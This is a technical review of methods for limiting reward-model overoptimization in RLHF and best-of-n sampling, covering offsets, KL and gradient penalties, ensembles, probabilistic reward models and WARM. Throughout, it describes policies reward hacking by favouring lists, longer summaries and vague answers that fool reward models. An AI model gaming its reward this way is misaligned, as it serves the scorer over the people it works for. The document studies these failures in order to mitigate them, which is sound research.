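Every comparison in a reward model's training data concerns a single prompt. Adding ten points to all answers to one prompt and subtracting ten from all answers to another therefore leaves the model's Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. These offsets are harmless when there is only one reward model, because best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and PPO subtracts the expected reward for that prompt, which contains the same offset. Wang and colleagues found that removing offsets without any other transformation made no difference to PPO's results. But offsets matter for a curved transformation such as the sigmoid, because they change which part of the curve a score falls on.

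They can also ruin an ensemble. Suppose three reward models score a sound response and an exploitative one, and only the first model is fooled:

| | Sound response | Exploitative response |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Model 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Model 3 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Model 1 with an offset of −10 | −9.0 | −7.0 |

Without the offset, the sound response's lowest score is 1.0 and the exploitative response's is −1.0, so worst-case scoring picks the sound one. With the offset, model 1 gives both responses their lowest score, and the exploitative response wins with −7 against −9. Variance-penalized scoring also goes wrong, because the offset raises the variance to 22.7 for the sound response but only to 8.3 for the exploitative one, and so the sound response gets the bigger penalty. Only the ranking by mean is unaffected, because the offset lowers both averages equally.

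Eisenstein and colleagues point out that offsets make an ensemble's median and minimum meaningless, and correct them by adding a small term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(\phi) = \mathcal{L}(\phi) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) + r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)^2\Big]$$

The extra term pushes the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero, which gives every prompt roughly the same midpoint. Reward models trained on labels for individual responses, such as "factual" or "not factual", don't need this term.

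Gao and colleagues shifted all of a reward model's scores by a single constant, which sets the average score to zero but leaves the differences between prompts. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt removes those differences. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, one reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

If the offsets are large, an uncorrected worst-case ensemble behaves like a single reward model on each prompt, under both best-of-n sampling and PPO. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that the ensemble's members share their errors.

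### The KL penalty

Ordinary best-of-n sampling has no direct counterpart to the KL penalty in PPO. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty with the policy and reward model fixed at 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty did not change the gold reward at a given KL. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower KL, so they describe its effect on the gold reward as equivalent to early stopping. However, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold.

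If this holds generally, the penalty gives a developer who can measure quality during training no benefit beyond that of stopping at the right moment. But Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO's clipping also limits each update, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, though they could not explain why. Eisenstein and colleagues report that the penalty complements an ensemble of reward models.

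*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that some recent training recipes drop the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, and proposes penalizing the size of the policy's gradient instead. A large gradient means that a small change to the policy would change the reward sharply, and they argue that reward hacking often exploits such sharp peaks. In one run, a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to fool a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on school mathematics problems, and the gradient grew just as the true reward collapsed. Penalizing the gradient prevented the collapse, and the method beat a KL penalty across their experiments. Their theory does not rule out flat regions where the reward model is wrong, so a broad bias could survive. Best-of-n sampling can't use this remedy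 because it computes no policy gradient.

### Reward models that change with the policy

A reward model usually stays fixed during PPO while the policy moves away from the responses it was trained on. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that more data from the starting policy can't fully solve this. If the reward model is too simple to match human judgment everywhere, training fits it best to the starting policy's responses, and a different fit would suit a later policy better. Their method pauses training at intervals and refits the reward model to the original comparisons, giving each pair the weight

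$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\pi_i$ the current one. Pairs that the current policy is likely to write count for more, and nobody has to label anything new. The refitted models led to better policies than standard PPO or DPO did on a summarization task and a chatbot task. In best-of-n sampling, the policy that supplies the candidates never changes, so $\pi_i = \pi_1$, every weight is 1, and the correction does nothing.

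The weights become unreliable if the policy has moved so far that a few pairs dominate. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO and reports faster training and better results on a separate test set.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, go further by updating the reward model at every training step. Their method, R2M, feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model, so the score depends on the policy's current state as well as on the text. To limit computation, they train only the part that reads the activations and the final scoring layer. They train on pairs made of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group, treating the higher-scoring one as preferred.

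R2M was tested with GRPO and RLOO, two algorithms that compare responses within a group. With RLOO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. On summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% in one setup and to 78.6% in another.

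These gains are surprising, because the reward model supplies its own labels. If it ranks an exploitative response first, the update trains it to score that response even higher. The baselines suggest this risk is real. When the researchers updated only the scoring layer in the same way, without the policy's activations, the summarization win rate fell to 66.9%, below plain RLOO. Feeding in the activations without updating the reward model was worse, at 50.6%. R2M seems to need both parts, and the rise in accuracy on held-out comparisons is the best evidence that it did more than reinforce its existing rankings. A developer could use the finished reward model to rank best-of-n candidates, but best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so the reward model would have no changes to track.

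### Limiting n and softening the choice

For best-of-n sampling, the simplest remedy is a smaller $n$, which plays the same role as early stopping in training. Khalaf and colleagues show that the gold reward changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses this result to search for the best $n$. HedgeTune needs a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, so a developer still has to obtain some reliable judgments.

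Another option is to keep $n$ large but stop always taking the top candidate. Soft best-of-n sampling picks candidate $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

With $\lambda$ near zero, the choice is random, which is the same as drawing one response from the reference policy. A very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n sampling. HedgeTune can tune $\lambda$ as well as $n$.

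Soft best-of-n sampling uses the gaps between scores, so the earlier proof doesn't apply to it. If the three responses in the first table are the candidates and $\lambda = 1$, it picks the overrated one 98% of the time with raw scores and 44% of the time after a sigmoid. KL-penalized training gives the same percentages, because soft best-of-n approximates the policy that maximizes PPO's objective, with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Reward shaping can therefore help soft best-of-n, even though it can't help ordinary best-of-n.

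### Penalizing unusual candidates

Regularized best-of-n sampling subtracts a penalty from each candidate's score before picking the highest. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, compare several penalties. The KL version amounts to choosing the candidate with the highest

$$r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

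so a response that the reference policy would rarely write needs a higher score to win. The log probability is a sum over tokens, which means that long responses tend to lose more. Another version penalizes a candidate for differing in meaning from the other candidates, and a third uses only its length. The simple length penalty did as well as the more elaborate ones or better. That points to length bias as a large part of what the penalties were correcting in these tests, although Ichihara and colleagues also show that a randomized version of the KL penalty protects against the worst case within a bounded set of reward errors.

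KL regularization may be too weak, because it lets a response's weight grow exponentially with its score. When $\beta = 1$, a four-point lead multiplies the weight by about 55. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, 2025) proves that best-of-n sampling suffers from reward hacking when $n$ is large, and proposes a method whose performance does not fall as $n$ grows. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains that this method replaces KL with chi-squared divergence, which makes the weight grow only linearly with the score. A badly inflated score therefore gives a response a much smaller advantage than it would under KL.

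Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative because it discourages all departures from the base policy, including improvements. They instead estimate how unfamiliar each response is to the reward model by training a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the score.

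They tested the penalty on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with up to 512 candidates per question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-n accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $n = 512$. With the penalty, accuracy at $n = 512$ was 81.1%. At the same $n$, the penalty raised accuracy from 8.5% to 10.1% on MATH-500, a harder mathematics benchmark, and from 1.7% to 11.0% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

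But on those two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response did even better, at 11.9% and 22.1%. The reward model's scores were making the choice worse, so the tests are stronger evidence that the penalty can limit the damage from a poor reward model than that it can extract useful information from one.

Yu and colleagues tested the penalty only for selection. A developer could also subtract it from PPO's reward, but the network learned what ordinary responses look like from the base model. As PPO moved the policy away from that model, even good responses might start to look unfamiliar to the network, and the penalty could act like a KL penalty. It is unclear whether the penalty would still identify exploitative responses.

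### A robotics test of soft selection

Soft selection has also been tested outside language. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot-control model propose up to 75 short action sequences at a time and used a simulator to pick one. They put known errors into the simulator, such as making the robot arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands, and measured how often the robot completed its task without breaking a safety rule, over 600 episodes per setting.

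| Simulator error | Always take the top score | Best soft setting |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Without any selection, the rate was 43.8%. The gains are modest, and the experiment may overstate them because the researchers identified a different best setting for each error type from the same episodes they used to measure the gain. With 600 episodes, each rate also has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points at the 90% confidence level.

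Another attempted remedy changed the relative weights of safety and task progress in the score. This worked well on one group of tasks but made results worse across the wider set when the simulated arm responded too weakly. As the number of candidates grew, the simulator misclassified more unsafe actions as safe, and no rule that relies only on its predictions can filter those out.

Khattar and colleagues kept the robot's policy fixed. Khalaf and colleagues also studied selection from a fixed model, as did Ichihara and colleagues. So none of these studies can show whether the same remedies would still work if the policy learned from the adjusted scores.

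## Testing reward model ensembles under best-of-n sampling and PPO

An ensemble changes the scores that both best-of-n sampling and PPO depend on, so it can affect either optimizer. Two studies from 2023 tested ensembles under both. Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles can eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they only reduce it. The disagreement still matters because ensembles remain the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares such methods.

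### Three scoring rules

Suppose $k$ reward models give a response the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$. Mean, worst-case and variance-penalized scoring combine them as

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response.

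Suppose five reward models each score a good response and a bad one. All five give the good response 0.5. One model greatly overrates the bad response, giving it 3.0, while the others give it 0.1, 0.0, −0.2 and 0.1.

| Rule | Good response | Bad response, one model wrong | Bad response, all five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Worst-case | 0.5 | −0.2 | 3.0 |
| Variance-penalized, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.5 | −0.13 | 3.0 |

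The mean ranks the bad response higher because one large error outweighs four sensible scores. The variance of those scores is 1.45, so the penalty removes 0.73 points and the good response ranks first again. But if all five models give the bad response 3.0, the variance is zero and every rule fails. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no calculation on the scores alone can detect an error like this, because the models would give the same scores if the response deserved them.

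These rules can also underrate a good response. If four models give an excellent response 1.0 and the fifth wrongly gives it −2.0, its mean is 0.4, its variance-penalized score is −0.32 and its worst-case score is −2.0. All three rules therefore rank it below the response that scored 0.5. The median, which Eisenstein and colleagues also tested, would be 1.0 and rank it first.

The right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores, because variance grows with the square of the scale. If every score in the first example were a tenth as large, the penalty would be a hundred times smaller and the bad response would again score higher, 0.053 to 0.050. A $\lambda$ that works for one set of reward models may therefore have almost no effect on another set whose scores are on a smaller scale.

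Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

$$R_\tau = -\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\tau}\Big)$$

The formula models an adversary who shifts weight towards the lowest scores, and $\tau$ sets how strongly that shift is penalized. The formula gives the mean when $\tau$ is very large and the minimum as $\tau$ approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\tau)$.

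The variance penalty can be very inaccurate when scores are far from normal, as they are in the example. At $\tau = 0.1$, the full formula gives the bad response −0.06, but the matching variance penalty gives −6.66, far below the lowest score from any of the five models. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\tau$ equal to PPO's KL coefficient by default. A coefficient of 0.01 worked well for Coste and colleagues, but under this default it would make $\lambda$ equal to 50, a hundred times the value they preferred. The derivation clarifies what each rule assumes, but it comes with no experiments. The default also looks risky for small ensembles, because a variance estimate from five members has a typical error of about 71%.

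### What partly shared errors do to an ensemble

Most real ensembles lie somewhere between one wrong member and five. If the members' errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their mean score has variance

$$v = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\Big)$$

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. At an error correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, the variance falls only to 60%, so the five models reduce variance as much as about 1.7 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab measured this effect on real evaluators and found that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

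They also prove a bound for best-of-n sampling. If the errors are roughly normal, the ensemble score of the selected response exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance of the ensemble's error, ignoring any offset shared by all responses to a prompt. Five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 have the same bound at $n = 12{,}500$ as one of them at $n \approx 290$. If their errors were independent, the bound would match that of a single model at $n \approx 7$.

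The guarantee requires the errors to behave the same way throughout the search. Best-of-n sampling helps satisfy this condition because its candidates all come from the reference policy, but Afrin and Shihab say their result does not cover training in which the policy and the errors change together. The same ensemble can therefore have a guarantee under best-of-n sampling but not under PPO.

### Results with synthetic labels

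Coste and colleagues used the gold-model simulation with open models. Their 1.4-billion-parameter policy answered general instructions. The 7-billion-parameter gold model came from AlpacaFarm, a research project that had trained it on human preferences. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and most of the published curves are for the 44-million size.

The five reward models in each ensemble learned from the same data, covering 46,000 prompts, and differed only in the random seed, which changed the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. Yet only some of the 44-million-parameter models led to overoptimization when used alone under best-of-n sampling. The model with the highest validation loss was one of the robust ones, so a developer who picked the model with the lowest validation loss could have chosen a vulnerable one.

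Under best-of-n sampling, worst-case and variance-penalized scoring showed no overoptimization up to $n = 12{,}500$, whether the labels were clean or a quarter of them were flipped. Mean scoring led to overoptimization with the flipped labels. All three methods still reached much higher gold rewards than the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones.

These percentages make the differences look larger than they are, because they depend on where the researchers set the zero of the reward scale. In the noisy setting, the ensembles had higher gold scores than the single models in about 58% of prompt-by-prompt comparisons.

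Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also limited the improvement. The ensembles remained stable when the noisy-label runs with the 0.01 penalty were extended from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. The penalty helped, but it wasn't enough by itself, since a single model with the same penalty still failed.

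The win rates against single models suggest that cautious scoring matters more under PPO. These results are for noisy labels:

| Size of reward models | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance-penalized | PPO, mean | PPO, variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Replacing the mean with the variance penalty added 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points under best-of-n sampling and 7 to 8 points under PPO. The PPO figures vary by about three points depending on which single model is the opponent, so the exact gap is uncertain. With the smallest reward models, averaging had almost no advantage over a single model under PPO.

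Changes in the members' disagreement during PPO help explain this. When the policy optimized the mean, the variance among the five scores almost tripled with clean labels. With noisy labels, it started higher and grew about 2.5-fold, but a variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ held that growth to about 20%. PPO on the mean was apparently moving the policy towards responses that only some members overrated, which best-of-n sampling can't do.

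Ensembles of four reward models performed noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth helped little. Performance was not very sensitive to $\lambda$ within the range the researchers tried.

The sample answers illustrate what the gold reward misses. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport "is a major hub". The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a more varied answer, but put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is roughly 14 miles south. The penalty reduced the repetition but could not supply knowledge that the reward models lacked.

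### Best-of-n sampling beyond 12,500 responses

In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) tested the same three scoring rules up to $n = 60{,}000$. The data were human comparisons, almost all in Chinese, and the optimization tests used roleplay conversations. Each ensemble had five members built on a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on data for the same task.

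Above about $n = 8{,}000$, all the ensembles showed some overoptimization. Coste and colleagues had stopped not far beyond that point, so their finding that ensembles eliminate overoptimization under best-of-n sampling may hold only for the range they tested.

However, Quan changed more than $n$. The labels came from people, and roleplay was hard to score. A reward model trained on the task in the ordinary way agreed with human choices only 56% of the time on test data, barely better than guessing. Weak reward models may have made the decline start earlier.

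Quan's own method trains separate scorers for qualities such as empathy and conversational sense, and a small network combines their scores. It stayed stable up to $n = 60{,}000$ and also beat the ensembles under PPO. But it learned from extra labels that a commercial language model supplied for each quality, so its advantage may come from those labels rather than a better way of combining scores.

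### Results with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and of replies from a digital assistant. For a third task, they trained models to judge whether a news summary was consistent with its source. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), then fine-tuned each one five times per task. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and size, from which they could build ensembles of five that either shared a pretraining run or did not.

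The 25 models performed almost identically on ordinary test data. At the largest size, they agreed with human choices between summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed much more on optimized responses. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose by 2.21 points. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points, about a quarter less than the original 2.21, when scored by models with different pretraining seeds.

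This is why pretrain ensembles did better. The win rates below, for the largest reward models with mean scoring, measure how often T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter evaluator, preferred the selected response to one from the policy before optimization.

| Reward model | Summaries, $n = 64$ | Dialogue, $n = 32$ |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

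T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it might share their mistakes. The researchers also used PaLM 2, a general language model, to judge the responses. Its judgments also showed that both kinds of ensemble beat single models. The advantage of pretrain ensembles over finetune ensembles was statistically significant for summaries but not for dialogue.

The choice of ensemble members mattered more than the scoring rule. Worst-case scoring with a pretrain ensemble reached 88.3% on summaries, slightly below mean scoring, and was generally the weakest rule. Cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller summarization models.

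Afrin and Shihab found a similar pattern in 2026 with five different evaluators, which chose among 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. Worst-case and variance-penalized scoring each picked a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems, compared with 10.0% for the mean, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The best single evaluator picked a correct answer for 7.5%. The language model that wrote the answers was so weak that only about a third of the test problems had any correct candidate, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between rules.

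Under reinforcement learning, ensembles again did better than single models, but the T5-XXL score could fall as optimization became stronger. These are the average scores on summaries for policies trained with mean scoring at three KL penalties:

| Reward model | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, 220 million | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Finetune ensemble, 220 million | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
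| Pretrain ensemble, 220 million | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Single, 770 million | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Finetune ensemble, 770 million | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Pretrain ensemble, 770 million | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

With the smallest reward models, all three kinds failed at the weakest penalty, though the pretrain ensemble lost the least. At 770 million parameters, only the pretrain ensemble was still improving. At 3 billion, all three were still improving, and the two ensembles ended almost equal, at 2.36 and 2.37. Different pretraining seeds therefore helped most when the individual reward models were weakest.

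The same effect is larger in the dialogue results. With the smallest reward models and a penalty of 0.025, the policy trained on a single model scored −0.35, the one trained on a finetune ensemble scored 0.04, and the one trained on a pretrain ensemble scored 1.22. With a penalty of 0.05, the pretrain ensemble policy scored 1.75, so even its score fell when the penalty was reduced.

The measured decline under reinforcement learning was larger with PaLM 2 as the evaluator than with T5-XXL. Evidently, an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models can miss some of the decline.

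### Habits that every member rewarded

A policy can also exploit an ensemble in ways that don't show up in an average score. Eisenstein and colleagues used pretrain ensembles of 770-million-parameter models with mean scoring, and looked for specific behaviors that became more common during reinforcement learning.

In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. During training on the ensemble, the share of lists rose to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the original post became about twice as long. On the news task, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer details that could be wrong. Ensembles brought only small gains on that task, probably because all the reward models gave high scores to the same simple strategy.

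Policies trained on individual members developed much the same habits, so the members disagreed too little for averaging to help much. However, the share of lists reached about 50% for only three of the five members. If the other two gave lists lower scores, worst-case scoring might have slowed the increase, but the researchers tracked these habits for only one way of combining scores, the mean.

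They also tracked the habits only under reinforcement learning, where ensembles failed to stop them, so the study doesn't show that best-of-n sampling would have avoided these habits. Best-of-n sampling might well have produced the same preference for lists. If the reference policy wrote lists 8% of the time, a draw of 32 answers would contain at least one list 93% of the time, and a reward model that strongly favored lists could select it almost every time. Longer summaries would be harder to obtain, because best-of-n sampling can't select a summary longer than any the reference policy writes.

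### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The most important difference is probably the source of the labels. In Coste and colleagues' simulation, the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so any bias it had, such as overrating long answers, would count as good performance. The label noise was random, so it did not add a consistent bias for a policy to exploit. Human labels can carry such biases, which Eisenstein and colleagues could detect by using a second evaluator that had never seen the preference data and by directly counting habits such as list-making.

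Training length may also have contributed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy until it had roughly converged, while most runs in the other study were much shorter. The stable 10,000-step runs are some evidence against this explanation, but they used synthetic labels.

The type of ensemble can't explain why Coste and colleagues got the more optimistic result. They used only finetune ensembles, which performed worse than pretrain ensembles when Eisenstein and colleagues compared the two. If ensemble type were the main cause, Coste and colleagues should have got the less optimistic result.

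The studies disagree less about best-of-n sampling. Ensembles improved the selected responses in both, and Eisenstein and colleagues reported falling gold rewards only under reinforcement learning. But they tested only up to $n = 64$, so they could not have seen the decline that Quan found at larger $n$.

The two groups also favored different scoring rules. Ensemble members disagree more when labels are noisy or reward models are very small, so a cautious rule can catch more errors. Both conditions were present in the main noisy-label experiments by Coste and colleagues, whose reward models were a fifth the size of the smallest ones Eisenstein and colleagues used. Consistent with this, Eisenstein and colleagues found a slight advantage for cautious rules at the small end of their range of model sizes.

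### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models take about five times the memory of one, and PPO needs them loaded alongside the policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes this memory requirement as prohibitive for large language models. Later researchers have therefore tried to get several scores from one network.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares two ensemble designs. In a linear-layer ensemble, the members share the whole network except the final layer, which produces the score. In a LoRA ensemble, each member also has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that slightly changes how the shared network processes text. If the network has $M$ parameters, a scoring layer has $L$ and an adapter has $A$, then a linear-layer ensemble of $k$ members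 needs $M + kL$ parameters and a LoRA ensemble needs $M + kL + kA$. Using $k$ separate models would take $k(M + L)$.

They tested ensembles of three reward models under both optimizers, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy with GPT-4 as the judge. Under best-of-n sampling, the LoRA ensemble matched three separate reward models and did better than the linear-layer design. Under PPO, where three separate models did not fit in memory, the LoRA ensemble gave the best results. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean reward worked about as well as using the mean alone.

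These results suggest that an ensemble that takes little compute can help under either optimizer. They are weaker evidence about overoptimization under best-of-n sampling, because the largest $n$ was 200, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only 4.3 nats. Zhang and colleagues also trained the LoRA ensemble in two stages and used the human-labeled data only in the second, which may account for some of its advantage.

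Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) had more success with shared networks in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*. They gave one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model three scoring layers and used the lowest of the three scores. Under PPO, with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this did about as well as three separate reward models and avoided the decline they saw with a single one. It also needed only one pass through the training data, compared with three for each separate model.

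The size of the improvement is surprising because the ensemble members are so similar. The three scoring layers use the same internal features, so if the shared network fails to distinguish a good response from an exploitative one, none of the layers can. The result may depend on the synthetic labels, which again came from a gold model with a consistent standard. Ahmed and colleagues did not test best-of-n sampling, so their experiment can't show whether the design also helps there.

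### Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

A single reward model can also output a range of plausible scores. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train a model called PURM to give each response a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that a person prefers one response to another is then the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over both ranges:

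$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma_{\text{sig}}(z)\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_1 - \mu_2,\; \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2\big)$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{sig}}$ is the sigmoid function. Ordinary preference data are enough to train the model. Training tends to narrow the ranges when the model ranks a pair correctly and widen them when it ranks a pair wrongly.

PURM measures uncertainty by how much a response's range overlaps with the ranges of other recent responses, instead of using $\sigma$ directly. It subtracts a multiple of the average overlap from the mean score. Sun and colleagues compared this method with ensembles of five in PPO experiments with a 3-billion-parameter policy and 8-billion-parameter reward models. They measured win rates against answers from GPT-4o, using a smaller version of that model as the judge.

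| Reward model | Steps to best win rate | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble, worst-case | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble, variance-penalized | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline by about 250 steps but hardly changed the best policy, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would have gained little from them. Fu and colleagues found something similar with reward shaping. PURM both delayed the decline and improved the best policy. With its uncertainty penalty turned off, it did about as well as an ordinary reward model, so most of the gain seems to come from the penalty.

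The overlap measure may have a weakness. A response that scores far above all the others overlaps with very little, so it receives a small penalty unless its own range is wide. If PURM wrongly gives an exploitative response a high score and a narrow range, the penalty could favor that response. Best-of-n sampling would be a good test of this because it selects for extreme scores, but Sun and colleagues used only PPO.

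Work on other probabilistic reward models started with best-of-n sampling. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) takes a trained reward model and estimates which other adapter weights would have fitted the data almost as well. This gives each response a normal distribution of scores, and the method subtracts a penalty when the distribution is wide. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) credits this approach with reducing overoptimization under best-of-n sampling. It also reports that a 2025 design by Lou and colleagues, which combines probabilistic scoring layers with ensembles, improved results with PPO and DPO as well as best-of-n sampling.

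## Testing weight-averaged reward models

Weight averaging merges several reward models into one, so only one model has to be run instead of a whole ensemble. WARM, the version Ramé and colleagues tested, differs from an ensemble in how it handles mistakes that only some of the models make, but it can't remove mistakes that all of them make.

### Building one reward model from several

WARM has four steps:

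1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example responses.
2. Freeze that model and train only a scoring layer on top of it. Every reward model starts from this same scoring layer.
3. Fine-tune several copies of the whole network on the same preference data, with small differences between the runs.
4. Average the copies, parameter by parameter:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

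where $\phi_i$ is the full set of parameters from run $i$ and $M$ is the number of runs. The saving applies only to scoring, since training still costs $M$ times as much as for one reward model.

The runs must differ, because averaging identical models changes nothing. Each run sees the data in a different order. The learning rate takes one of three values between 0.00001 and 0.0001, and the dropout rate, the share of units switched off at random during training, is 5% or 10%. The runs can also start from different checkpoints from step 1, saved after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 training steps. Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging several checkpoints from a single run, which takes less compute but improved accuracy less.

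The main experiments used ten reward models, ranked by accuracy on 92,000 comparisons between summaries that came from different language models than the training summaries did. WARM with six models therefore averages the weights of the six most accurate ones.

### Why the averaged network still works

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces a network that works poorly. Suppose that in one network, unit 1 detects rudeness and unit 2 detects spelling mistakes, and in the other network these roles are swapped. The two networks can give identical scores, but each unit in the averaged network mixes the two detectors.

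Shared pretraining largely prevents this. Each unit starts with the same function in every copy, and a short fine-tuning run changes those functions only slightly. The shared scoring layer also helps, because a randomly initialized layer would distort the network's features early in fine-tuning.

The property that WARM needs is called linear mode connectivity. For any mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the mixed model must be at least as accurate as the corresponding mixture of the two accuracies:

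$$\text{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1 + \lambda\phi_2\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\text{Acc}(\phi_1) + \lambda\,\text{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

Two reward models that are each 76% accurate have linear mode connectivity if every model on the straight line between their weights is at least 76% accurate. The property fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random parameters. Ramé and colleagues checked it for several pairs of reward models, and it held each time. The improvement from averaging was small, since all the accuracies they plot are between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

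A developer should repeat this check for each new kind of reward model. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports averaging an image reward model with its base model to try to preserve the base model's visual reasoning. The merged model predicted preferences no better than the reward model alone. On tests of visual understanding, it scored below the weighted average of the two models' accuracies, so linear mode connectivity did not hold. This isn't a direct test of WARM, which averages several fine-tuned models rather than a fine-tuned model and its base. But it shows that shared pretraining doesn't guarantee linear mode connectivity on every task.

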